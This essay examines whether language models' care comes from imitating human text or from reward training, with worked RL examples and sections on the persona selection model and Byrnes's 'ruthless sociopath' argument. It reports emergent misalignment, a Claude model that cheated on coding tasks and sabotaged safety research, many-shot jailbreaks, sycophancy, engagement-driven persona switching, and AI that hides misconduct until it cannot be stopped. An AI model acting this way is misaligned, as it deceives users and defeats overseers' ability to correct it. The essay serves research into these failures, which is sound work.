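# Care learned from human text and care shaped by reward in language models

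## How imitation and reward train a model, and what care means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), picks one, and adds it to the text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people bring them personal troubles like failed exams, illnesses and quarrels as well as work. The assistants often respond with what looks like concern, which could have two sources. Developers first train a model to predict a large amount of mostly human writing, much of which shows people looking after one another. Later they score the model's own answers and train it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers disagree about how much each source contributes, whether the scoring weakens what the model learned from the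 writing, and whether the result counts as care.

Suppose a student tells an assistant that she has failed her nursing exam for the second time, has told nobody, and feels like giving up. In a *factual* reply, the assistant gives the resit rules and the deadline. In an *attentive* reply, it notices that she is dealing with this alone, asks whether there is someone she could tell, and then gives the deadline, which is nine days away. In a *flattering* reply, it assures her that the examiners were wrong and that someone so gifted has nothing to change. Every training method changes the probabilities of these replies, but different methods use different evidence.

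### Training on what somebody wrote

Training begins with *pretraining*. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as learning to predict what comes next in a document, given its beginning. The document may be a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread. If a forum thread contains the student's message, training raises the probability of the reply that follows, token by token, whether that reply is kind or sneering. The training signal is only what the writer wrote, and nobody grades whether the reply was good.

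A model fresh from pretraining, called a *base model*, has no settled habit of answering people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with other politicians, legislative deadlines and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. It could just as well follow the student's message with her next paragraph, a stranger's reply or an advert for a tutoring firm. A base model can imitate many characters, which researchers call *personas*, and the preceding text determines which one appears. Developers can use this to get helpful replies without further training. Marks and colleagues mention an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's message, making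 a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

*Post-training* is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers collect messages paired with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The learning rule is the same next-token rule as before, applied to a hand-picked set of documents. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, describes the ideal case, in which the model comes as close as it can to the distribution of answers that the example writers would give. So if four in five example writers answer messages like the student's attentively and the fifth answers factually, the ideal model answers attentively 80% of the time and factually 20% of the time, whether or not the attentive answers are better.

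A model trained to imitate example answers also picks up the outlook of whoever wrote them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular example sets and tracked the positions the models took on contested topics. On immigration, a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, became more neutral by 0.38 on a probability scale within about the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, hardly changed in neutrality (0.01) but became more supportive by 0.15.

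Both of those sets contain answers that a model wrote, so a model trained on them does not learn only from humans. GPT-3.5 had already gone through reward training, and a new model that imitates its answers picks up some of the effects of that training. An attentive manner acquired in SFT may therefore come from human authors, from an earlier model's reward training, or from a mix of the two that no one can now separate.

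### Training on a score

*Preference optimization* trains on pairs of answers to the same message, one chosen and one rejected, such as an attentive reply that raters preferred to a flattering one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method, measures how much the model's probability for each reply has changed from that of a frozen earlier copy. Training then raises the attentive reply's probability relative to the flattering one's, strongly at first and more gently as the gap between those changes grows. The comparison carries no information about what the two answers have in common, so training on a pair of equally kind replies does little for kindness. Something similar seems to happen with values in general. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets expressed nearly the same values, and that training on them seldom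 undid what SFT had set. When they built pairs that differed in values, preference optimization did shift the model's positions.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes the answers itself. Developers generate several replies to the student's message, score each one, and adjust the model so that the high-scoring replies become more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can check the result and score it. No program can check whether a reply was good for the student, so that score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's comparisons to predict which reply a rater would prefer. The score applies to the whole reply and doesn't identify which sentence earned it, or why.

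Imitation and reward are better distinguished by their training signals than by when they occur in training. SFT comes late, for example, but is entirely imitation. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied versions of the open model Olmo 3 whose developers had applied RL directly to the base model, with no SFT in between. And as Lambert recounts, OpenAI mixed next-word prediction on ordinary pretraining documents into InstructGPT's RL stage, because RL alone had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

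### What reward does to the probabilities

RL with no added constraint maximises average reward, and the surest way to do that is to give the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would not prevent it. If the attentive reply were the best one, the model would still send identical text to everyone who wrote the same message.

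Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, the model as it stood before RL. With $\pi$ for the new model's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's and $r(y)$ for the reward of answer $y$, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. It is zero when the two models behave identically. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model, so a small $\beta$ allows more drift.

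At the best mix of answers, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That requires $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to have the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Fan proves in a few lines that this is the only maximum. The new probability of an answer is its old probability times an exponential bonus for reward. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward plays the part of evidence.

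In an example with invented numbers, the model before RL gives the factual reply with probability 0.6, the attentive one with 0.3 and the flattering one with 0.1. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, a one-point gap means that raters prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, so these raters tend to prefer attentive replies to bare facts, and flattering replies to both. At $\beta = 1$ the unnormalised weights are $0.6e \approx 1.63$, $0.3e^2 \approx 2.22$ and $0.1e^3 \approx 2.01$. Dividing each by their sum, 5.86, gives the new probabilities.

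| Reply | Before RL | Reward | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.6 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Attentive | 0.3 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At $\beta = 1$ the attentive reply is the most likely even though flattery scores higher, because the model started out three times as likely to be attentive as to flatter. At $\beta = 0.5$ each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by about 7.4 instead of 2.7. This outweighs the attentive reply's initial advantage, and flattery gets two thirds of the probability.

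The probability of the attentive reply rises and then falls as $\beta$ increases. Under this formula, an answer gains probability only while its reward exceeds the average reward of the model's current answers, and as flattery spreads, that average climbs past the attentive reply's reward of 2. With these numbers, the attentive reply peaks at 0.38, with $\beta$ near 1.1, and loses probability under any stronger pressure. The same reward can therefore strengthen attentiveness when applied lightly and crowd it out when applied heavily. The formula does not favour flattery as such. If the last two rewards are swapped, so that raters prefer attention to flattery, the attentive reply rises to 0.72 at $\beta = 1$.

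An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the starting probability. Real models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have much the same effect in practice. Suppose there were a fourth reply, far better than the others, with a starting probability of one in a million and a reward of 10. At $\beta = 1$ the formula raises its probability nearly four-thousandfold, to about 0.4%. But an actual training run has to draw the reply before it can reward it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which describes this kind of reweighting as "an idealized form" of penalized RL, approximates the reweighting by drawing 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference model. Even then, the one-in-a-million reply would turn up for fewer than one prompt in a hundred. SFT avoids this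 problem because somebody can write the missing answer and train the model to imitate it.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Lambert notes that the starting probabilities usually come from the model after SFT rather than the base model, so imitation of chosen examples has already changed them before reward training begins. This can affect the result considerably. If SFT had moved the probabilities of the student's three replies to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the same rewards would give the attentive reply a probability of 0.67 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.48 for $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 0.38 and 0.27 with the earlier starting probabilities. Flattery would still be slightly more likely than the attentive reply at $\beta = 0.5$.

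The algorithms are approximations as well. Fan says the equations describe a target that practical methods need not reach. One example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method that grades each answer against others to the same prompt. In its original form, GRPO applies the penalty to each token separately. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) argues that this ignores how a token changes everything after it. A reply that opens by blaming the examiners is likely to continue as flattery, but the penalty on the opening words does not reflect this. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also finds that GRPO draws its samples from a slightly older copy of the model and does not correct the penalty for this, so the training step does not in general follow the intended objective.

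Some developers drop the penalty altogether, as Olmo 3's did in its main RL stage. The formula then no longer applies, and its limiting case is the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe, though real training runs stop long before that limit. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training, averaged over 15 tasks. In the line of Olmo 3 models trained to reason step by step, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety, and the unpenalized RL stage restored about 4%. The SFT examples came from just two other models, which probably explains the size of the drop. The result shows that imitation can narrow a model more than reward does, but it doesn't show that preference-based rewards are harmless, because the RL stage rewarded success on checkable tasks rather than answers that pleased people.

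A reward model is an approximation of what people want, and people disagree about that. Korbak and colleagues cite two early projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Lambert writes that when training relies too heavily on such an approximation, the score usually keeps rising while quality, judged by other means, peaks and then declines.

Finally, the formula treats each message separately, but a real model uses the same weights to answer every message. Rewarding an attentive reply to the nursing student also changes, in ways nobody chose, what the model writes to a widower or a customer with a late parcel. A good part of the dispute over care depends on how far the change spreads and what form it takes, which are empirical questions.

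### Care as a disposition

*Care* here means a lasting tendency to notice how others are faring and to act for their good, rather than a single attentive reply. It shows in a model's behaviour across many situations and in the internal representations behind that behaviour. This definition leaves open whether a model feels anything. *Imitation-derived care* is care that a model acquired by predicting text, and *reward-shaped care* is care that training on scores created or changed. Most deployed assistants probably have a mix of the two.

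Bhatia and colleagues faced a similar problem in defining a model's values, and their solution carries over fairly well. They asked the model 50 questions on each of 11 topics, drew five answers to each question, had another model classify the position each answer took, and defined the value as the average. Their topics were political, so the results do not bear directly on concern for people, but any disposition is a pattern over many cases and takes many cases to measure.

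Philosophers also distinguish *final* concern, which is concern for someone's welfare for its own sake, from *instrumental* concern, which serves some further end. A shop assistant may ask after a customer's mother because he wonders how she is, or because customers who like him buy more, and he would usually behave the same way in either case. A trained model's behavior is ambiguous in the same way. The reweighting formula cannot resolve this, because it describes which replies become more likely and not what inside the model produces them. An attentive reply could come from something that tracks the student's interests, something that tracks approval, or a habit of writing gently whenever a message contains sad words. Telling these apart requires looking at cases where they would lead to different replies, and three marks of care are useful for this.

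One feature of care is that the behaviour *aims at the other's welfare*. The test is to change what would be good for the person while keeping the emotional tone the same, and see whether the reply changes. If a student's resit deadline is tonight, a caring reply mentions it early. Even if the student wants to hear that the examiners were wrong, the reply says so only if there is reason to think they were. Warmth is a poor guide here, because a model can pick up a gentle style while serving people no better. Lambert compares a blunt and a gentle answer to someone panicking about a presentation. Both contain sensible advice about practice and rest, and they differ mostly in style. When warmth comes at the expense of truth or of the person's interests, the result is *sycophancy*.

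Care should also extend to new cases. A model that responds well to distress in familiar wording might miss it in a terse work email, or might look after the user while ignoring a third person whom the user is about to hurt. Good results on cases close to the training data are weak evidence of how a model will handle less similar ones. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues on a street-navigation task, in which models trained with compass directions were tested with "left" and "right" instead. SFT lowered accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%. The SFT model had seemed competent until the instructions changed. Finding a route is very different from comforting someone, though, so it would be rash to conclude that reward generalises better than imitation where care is concerned.

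The remaining mark is that the behaviour *holds under pressure*. Pressure can come within a conversation, as when the student insists that she only wants to hear she was robbed, or when the company running the assistant has instructed it to keep people chatting. It can also come from further training that rewards the opposite behaviour. A model may keep showing concern through an hour of pleading and still stop after a modest amount of such training, because pleading changes only the model's input, whereas training changes its weights.

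## The view that care comes from human text

Some researchers think that an assistant's concern for its users comes mostly from the people it learned to imitate in pretraining. The fullest case for this is the *persona selection model*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, published in February 2026. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, a model that notices that the nursing student has told nobody is simulating the sort of person who would notice. Post-training made that character the usual one, but the material for it came from human writers.

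### Why predicting text means modelling people

A model that predicts text well has to keep track of the people in it. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to separate what Linda knows from what David wants. Similarly, when one forum poster consoles another, the next words depend on what a kind person would notice and what they would leave unsaid.

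*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone may write stiffly at work and loosely to friends and still have a single persona, because their values are the same in both. A model that infers the persona from the opening of a text can predict the rest more easily, which would explain why next-word training produces personas.

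Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated the idea. They list several predecessors, including Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both described language models in 2022 as modelling the agents behind a text. janus called the model a *simulator* and distinguished it from the characters it simulates. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *janus simulators* illustrates this with a GPT model that says it likes the blogger. In the example, the model neither likes him nor is lying, because the words belong to a character. A simulated Darth Vader would have threatened him instead. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) credits Shanahan and colleagues (2023) with the point that pretraining on many roles, attitudes and styles gives a model a range of personas. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argued in 2025 that developers had described the Assistant's character in little detail,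 leaving the model to fill in much of it.

The persona selection model adds a claim about how long characters last. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, the simulator view treats characters as fleeting, whereas Marks and colleagues hold that post-training concentrates the model on the helpful assistant without deleting the other roles. Care in the sense of a lasting tendency needs something like this, because a character who appears only briefly can act kindly but doesn't last long enough to have such a tendency.

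### How one example changes a character

After pretraining, the model has many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and some are more probable than others. The Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Marks and colleagues treat each post-training example as evidence about which hypothesis is right. If an example pairs the message $x$ with the reply $y$, the characters who would have given that reply to that message become more probable:

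$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(\text{character}) \times P(y \mid x, \text{character})$$

This is Bayes' rule again, but applied to characters, whereas the RL reweighting formula applies it to replies. Suppose the model starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant, and a developer trains it on the attentive reply to the nursing student. The numbers are invented.

| Character | Before | Chance of writing the attentive reply | After |
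|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk clerk | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Caring helper | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Flatterer | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Suppose a widower now asks how to cancel his late wife's phone contract, and the caring helper would acknowledge his loss nine times in ten, the clerk one time in ten and the flatterer three times in ten. The model acknowledges it with probability 0.36 before training and 0.73 after the single example about an exam, although nobody trained the model on widowers. If this is roughly how training works, both care and its opposite can spread to new cases without anyone anticipating them.

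One example changes a real model far less than this. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of the idea, in which post-training only updates a predictive model in this way, is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. They also say post-training can teach new skills. For instance, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's syntax for operating software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it.

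Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation changes how probable each one is. Marks and colleagues explain *many-shot jailbreaks* this way. In these attacks, a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant granting harmful requests, which is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant will grant any request. An hour of pleading from the student could have a similar effect if the Assistant gives way a little each time and each concession makes an obliging character more probable.

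A rater's preferences vary between prompts and even between times of day. The essay *are we aligning the model or just its mask* argues that this gives mixed signals about what the Assistant should be like. A model trained on such contradictory data might act like noticeably different characters in different contexts. A user could then get a caring answer to one question and an impersonal answer to the next, without any malfunction in the model.

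### Evidence from narrow training

The most striking support comes from experiments in which training a model on one narrow habit changed its character. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, meaning code with holes an attacker could use. Marks and colleagues report that the model went on to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour at odds with what developers and users want. The character-based explanation is that a competent and ethical assistant would be unlikely to write such code, so training on it makes the model more likely to take on a malicious, subversive or sarcastic character, which also affects its answers to questions unrelated to code.

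Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, but an unbroken run of insecure answers is evidence of malice. This may explain why the training produced a malicious Assistant and not a careless one. Suppose carelessness starts out 50 times as probable as malice, and that a malicious programmer plants a hole every time while a careless one leaves a hole in 40% of tasks. Under the update rule, each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice over carelessness by 2.5, so after five in a row malice is about twice as probable.

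But it is also a weakness in the theory that this answer is so easy to give. If the model had merely become a sloppy programmer, a defender could have chosen other numbers and called that the expected result. Much of the evidence that Marks and colleagues survey comes from published experiments that they explain after the fact, and they list testable predictions as future work.

Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming for example that the United States has 38 states. Little connects the two habits except that the same kind of person would have both. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator.

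*Inoculation prompting* tests the explanation more directly. Researchers train a model on the same insecure code but change the user's message to ask for insecure code explicitly. Marks and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Wichers, Tan and their respective colleagues, report that the model then does not become broadly malicious. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches him to act, whereas praising him for real bullying teaches him to bully. They also describe the method working at Anthropic, where a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks had also begun to sabotage safety research. The sabotage stopped when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating.

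Inoculation can also be explained without characters. Examples of insecure code written on request teach little to a model that already writes it on request, so training on them changes the model little. This overlaps with the character theory, which also implies that a requested act carries little information, because the update rule leaves the characters' probabilities unchanged when all of them would give the same reply. But the character theory better explains why training without inoculation should lead to fantasies of world domination and not just to worse code, which the other explanation leaves unexplained.

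Plain description can also change the Assistant. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, though that training had included no German replies. Answering in German is much simpler than having a moral character, but the result suggests that training on descriptions of an assistant affects how a model plays one. Evidence from inside the networks also suggests this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), for example, finds internal directions for character traits within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of one open model, OLMo-3.

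### What comes along with care

In people, concern for others comes with other traits. Someone who sits with a distressed friend usually has reasons for doing it and feelings about how it goes, and is unlikely to lie to that friend an hour later. If a model's care comes from simulating such people, these traits should tend to appear together, and training that strengthens one should strengthen the others.

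Assistants display feelings that nobody seems to have trained into them. Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and joy when they finish a hard debugging task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage such displays, and panic doesn't help a model play Pokémon. They think the model is probably predicting what a person in the Assistant's position would express.

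Marks and colleagues therefore recommend judging a training example by asking what sort of person would give that reply, whereas a developer would normally ask whether the reply is the one she wants. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its hidden instructions confidential. It could reward the reply "I do not have a system prompt" or a reply admitting that there is one the assistant cannot disclose. Both keep the instructions confidential, but rewarding the first favours a character who lies. Rewarding unfailing eagerness toward abusive users might also favour a dishonest character, because a person who behaved that way would probably be hiding frustration.

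The same reasoning applies to uncaring acts. A phone company might reward its assistant for steering bereaved customers toward a more expensive contract. The tactic is used in only one kind of conversation, but the characters most likely to use it would also exploit a frightened patient or a lonely teenager. Rewarding it makes all their other habits more likely too, so the assistant's whole character may get worse in conversations that the company never looked at. If the company's instructions told the assistant to mention the more expensive contract, the bereaved customer would be no better off, but the same sentence would be weaker evidence of callousness, so the damage would probably spread less.

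Human text also contains traits that nobody would want in a carer. The Assistant is an AI, and AIs in fiction include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal. They also worry that a character with human traits might regard itself as mistreated, and that the model might then simulate how a resentful person would behave, whether or not there is anyone there to mistreat. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* argues more generally that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the Assistant inherits whatever values the fragments contain, including ones its developers never intended.

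Marks and colleagues would therefore add better role models to the training text, such as stories about AIs that behave admirably. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that more descriptions of benign AI behaviour in pretraining data led to more benign assistants, and more descriptions of malign behaviour to more malign ones.

A good character may not be enough to help someone well. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, accept that post-training selects a stable and prosocial Assistant, but point out that a skilled adviser comforts a person in crisis, challenges a person in denial and sticks to procedure when the question is about logistics. A uniformly gentle Assistant would fail the person in denial. This is consistent with the theory, since human text contains skilled advisers as well as nice ones, but a developer who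 selects for niceness won't necessarily get the skill.

### Whether anything stands behind the character

The argument so far assumes that an assistant's behaviour comes from its character. Marks and colleagues aren't sure that character fully explains it, and they describe a range of possibilities that differ in how much *agency* (roughly, pursuing preferred outcomes by reasoning about consequences) lies outside any character.

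The *masked shoggoth* view, named after an alien creature, is at one end. It holds that the model has aims of its own, which we may not be able to understand, and plays the Assistant the way an actor plays Hamlet. The model could use the role for its own aims, just as the actor could make Hamlet argue for higher actors' pay. The Assistant's care would then be weak evidence of what the system would do in an extreme situation. The essay *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* doubts that there is a single coherent entity behind the masks.

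The *operating system* view, at the other end, treats the model as a neutral engine running a simulation and the Assistant as a person inside it. The engine has no goals for the Assistant, just as the laws of physics have none for human beings. If this view is right, making the system care only requires making the character care.

The *router* lies between them. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains an assistant to maximise user engagement. The model might learn to keep several personas with different personalities and interests, continuously estimate how likely the user is to be bored, and switch personas whenever that estimate gets too high. This is perhaps the most troubling picture for the view that care comes from text, because every persona could be sincere even though the model switches between them to keep the user engaged.

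In the nursing student's conversation, the model might begin as a warm listener, when the estimated chance that she is bored is 10%. As her messages get shorter, the estimate passes 50%, and the model switches to an indignant friend who thinks the examiners are a disgrace. She writes back at length. When she loses interest again, a third persona tells her about its own failed exams. The listener wants her to feel better, and the friend is sincerely angry on her behalf. None of the personas aims to keep her online, but the system as a whole behaves as if it had that aim. The character who would tell her to log off and fill in the resit form would end the conversation, so training on engagement might also favour switching away from him before he could say it.

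Questioning the personas would not reveal this, because none of them has anything to hide. The timing might reveal it, if the changes of character follow the student's attention rather than her needs. Marks and colleagues give a similar example about honesty. A model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might learn to simulate a well-informed persona who lies about them, or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who truthfully denies knowing about them.

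The router's agency, as they describe it, is limited. The switching mechanism is crude compared with the personas, so it may not work in situations unlike its training, and its effective goal is probably easy to guess from what the developer rewarded. It also cannot drop the personas altogether, so each stretch of text still reads as if some character wrote it.

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect that most agency belongs to the characters. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, though they call this very poorly understood and cite evidence on both sides. The second is that reusing characters is the easy way to satisfy the training. In nearly all post-training, the desired replies are ones a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have given in conversation, so there is little reason for training to produce a separate agent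 in a network that can already simulate such people. Evolution similarly made wings and flippers by modifying existing forelimbs. However, networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL alone, so whatever pursues the win in those networks cannot be a character from human text.

Their own tests on trained models don't settle the matter. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. They count this against the stronger shoggoth pictures, because if the model had aims of its own, one might expect those aims to show when it isn't playing the Assistant.

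Another test shows that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes as the user. The researchers wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a dice problem, among the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply, among those it least prefers. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it in the user's voice. The model wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. A similar tilt appeared across 50 versions of the message, which paired five liked tasks with five disliked ones and swapped heads and tails in half the versions. The base model from which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was developed typically gave each side about 50%.

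Each of the pictures can account for this. Defenders of the shoggoth picture can conclude that the model itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences. Those who favour the operating system picture can call it *persona leakage*, in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, including other people's lines. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. They conclude only that a post-trained model is not purely a predictor of text.

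The comparison with the base model seems the most informative part for care. Pretraining presumably taught the base model that poisoning a water supply is terrible, but this knowledge didn't affect its coin flips. The bias appeared only after post-training, and it extended to text that post-training had hardly touched. So even if human text supplies the character, later training may be needed to make a preference for the decent outcome stable. However, the experiment measures an aversion to certain tasks, which is not the same as concern for a particular person.

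Marks and colleagues are confident that the character is important to how current assistants behave, but less confident that this will last, because more post-training gives a model more opportunity to learn aims that belong to no character. Developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues have the impression that the theory predicted assistants' behaviour about as well at the end of the year as before. They find it plausible that this will continue, but also that the theory will become much less useful, particularly if developers start rewarding work so unlike anything in human writing that no character from the text could do it.

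## The view that reward will displace imitated care

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of possible future AI that learns the way brains do, agrees that today's assistants are mostly kind and that they learned kindness by imitating kind people in human text. He doesn't expect it to last, because he thinks that far more capable systems will have to get their abilities from reward and that the usual sort of reward gives a system no reason to care about anyone. He makes this argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and again, as a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. By a ruthless sociopath, Byrnes means a system that deceives and exploits people whenever that serves its aims and doesn't care whether they live.

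### Kindness as a by-product of imitation

Byrnes argues that a system that proves theorems or runs a company can't be choosing its outputs at random, so something must explain how it finds the good ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the system does what a skilled person would do in the same situation. The other is what he calls *consequentialism* (a way of choosing actions, not the ethical theory), in which the system searches for actions that bring about a preferred future outcome.

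He puts imitation's share in current language models at about 99% and illustrates this with guessed numbers for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained model might write the proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises that to 0.1%, and RL on people's or AIs' preferences raises it to 1%. RL on *verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, raises it to 30%. Counted in factors of ten, pretraining contributes 47 of the 49.5, which is about 95% rather than 99% but still most of the increase.

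The count is a better guide to ability than to character, though. Most of those 47 factors are needed just to write mathematics at all, but much smaller changes can alter how a model treats people. In the nursing student example, reward raised the flattering reply from 10% to 66%, less than one factor of ten. A model could therefore get nearly all its ability from text while reward determines how it treats the student.

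Byrnes calls pretraining a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because nothing like it happens in brains. A listener's brain predicts sounds, but speaking requires commands to the throat and tongue, and no simple procedure turns those predictions into commands. People do imitate each other, but only when they want to. Someone may try skateboarding after seeing an admired friend take it up, but may be put off if he sees a person he despises doing it. A person with no social drives could read a thousand kind replies to students who had failed exams. She would learn what kind people write and how students react, but she would feel no urge to write such a reply herself. Training a base model on the same threads makes it more likely to write such replies, without any desire being involved.

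Byrnes trusts the kindness of present models up to a point, because kind acts in human writing are seldom part of a scheme. A model that imitates kind people therefore mostly imitates people who stay kind when circumstances change. He finds it implausible that today's assistants are pleasant mainly to hide scheming, particularly those from before RLVR became widespread.

### What selection for competence does

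Byrnes sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds: lasting kindness, opportunistic kindness that would end once betrayal benefited the model, and erratic or grumpy behaviour. He shows their shares in pie charts without numbers and calls the picture oversimplified. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose pretraining leaves 60% lasting kindness, 3% opportunistic kindness and 37% erratic behaviour. Training on raters' preferences removes the erratic behaviour but can't separate the two kinds of kindness, because they look identical to a rater. Their ratio stays at 20 to 1, so their shares become about 95% and 5%.

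RLVR then rewards success at tasks. If the lasting kind succeeds 60% of the time and the opportunistic kind, which also cheats, succeeds 90%, each round of selection multiplies the opportunistic kind's odds by 1.5. Its share reaches 28% after five rounds and 56% after eight.

The result depends almost entirely on how much cheating helps. If checks caught enough cheats to bring the opportunist's success down to 60%, the shares would not change. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate between competence gained and trustworthiness lost. He grants that developers can improve the rate, since early RLVR tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating. He is mildly sceptical that they can bring the loss to zero, because an agent can do almost any job better with more resources and power. His evidence that the loss has already begun is weak and consists mostly of reports from heavy users that newer reasoning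 models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* points out that Claude 3.7 visibly gamed its tasks and that Claude 4 did so significantly less after Anthropic worked on the problem. Byrnes replies that developers can fix obvious cheating like any other obvious fault. He worries about misconduct that a capable system holds back until nobody can stop it, because correcting it after it first happens would be too late.

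### Why he expects reward to take over

Byrnes expects language models to go on getting their abilities mostly from imitation. In that case, he thinks, they will never become superintelligent, and some other kind of AI will. If someone does find a way to take language models far beyond human data, he thinks the only way to do it is to have them draw fully on consequentialism. He thinks both paths lead to ruthless AI by default.

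Byrnes supports this view with a thought experiment. Humans invented language, science and industry without outside training data. He imagines millions of language models shut in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks what they would need to make comparable discoveries. He thinks they would have to keep changing their weights, because he doubts that whole new sciences would fit in a model's context window. They would also need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept what worked, "what worked" would become an objective, and after enough centuries nearly all their training would come from it, diluting what they had learned from human text to almost nothing.

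Byrnes made these judgements about the limits of language models in 2025 and early 2026, and newer models could overturn them sooner than any other part of his case. If they are wrong, he relies on the second half of the dilemma. He says developers who got language models to superintelligence would probably do so by removing what keeps today's models benign.

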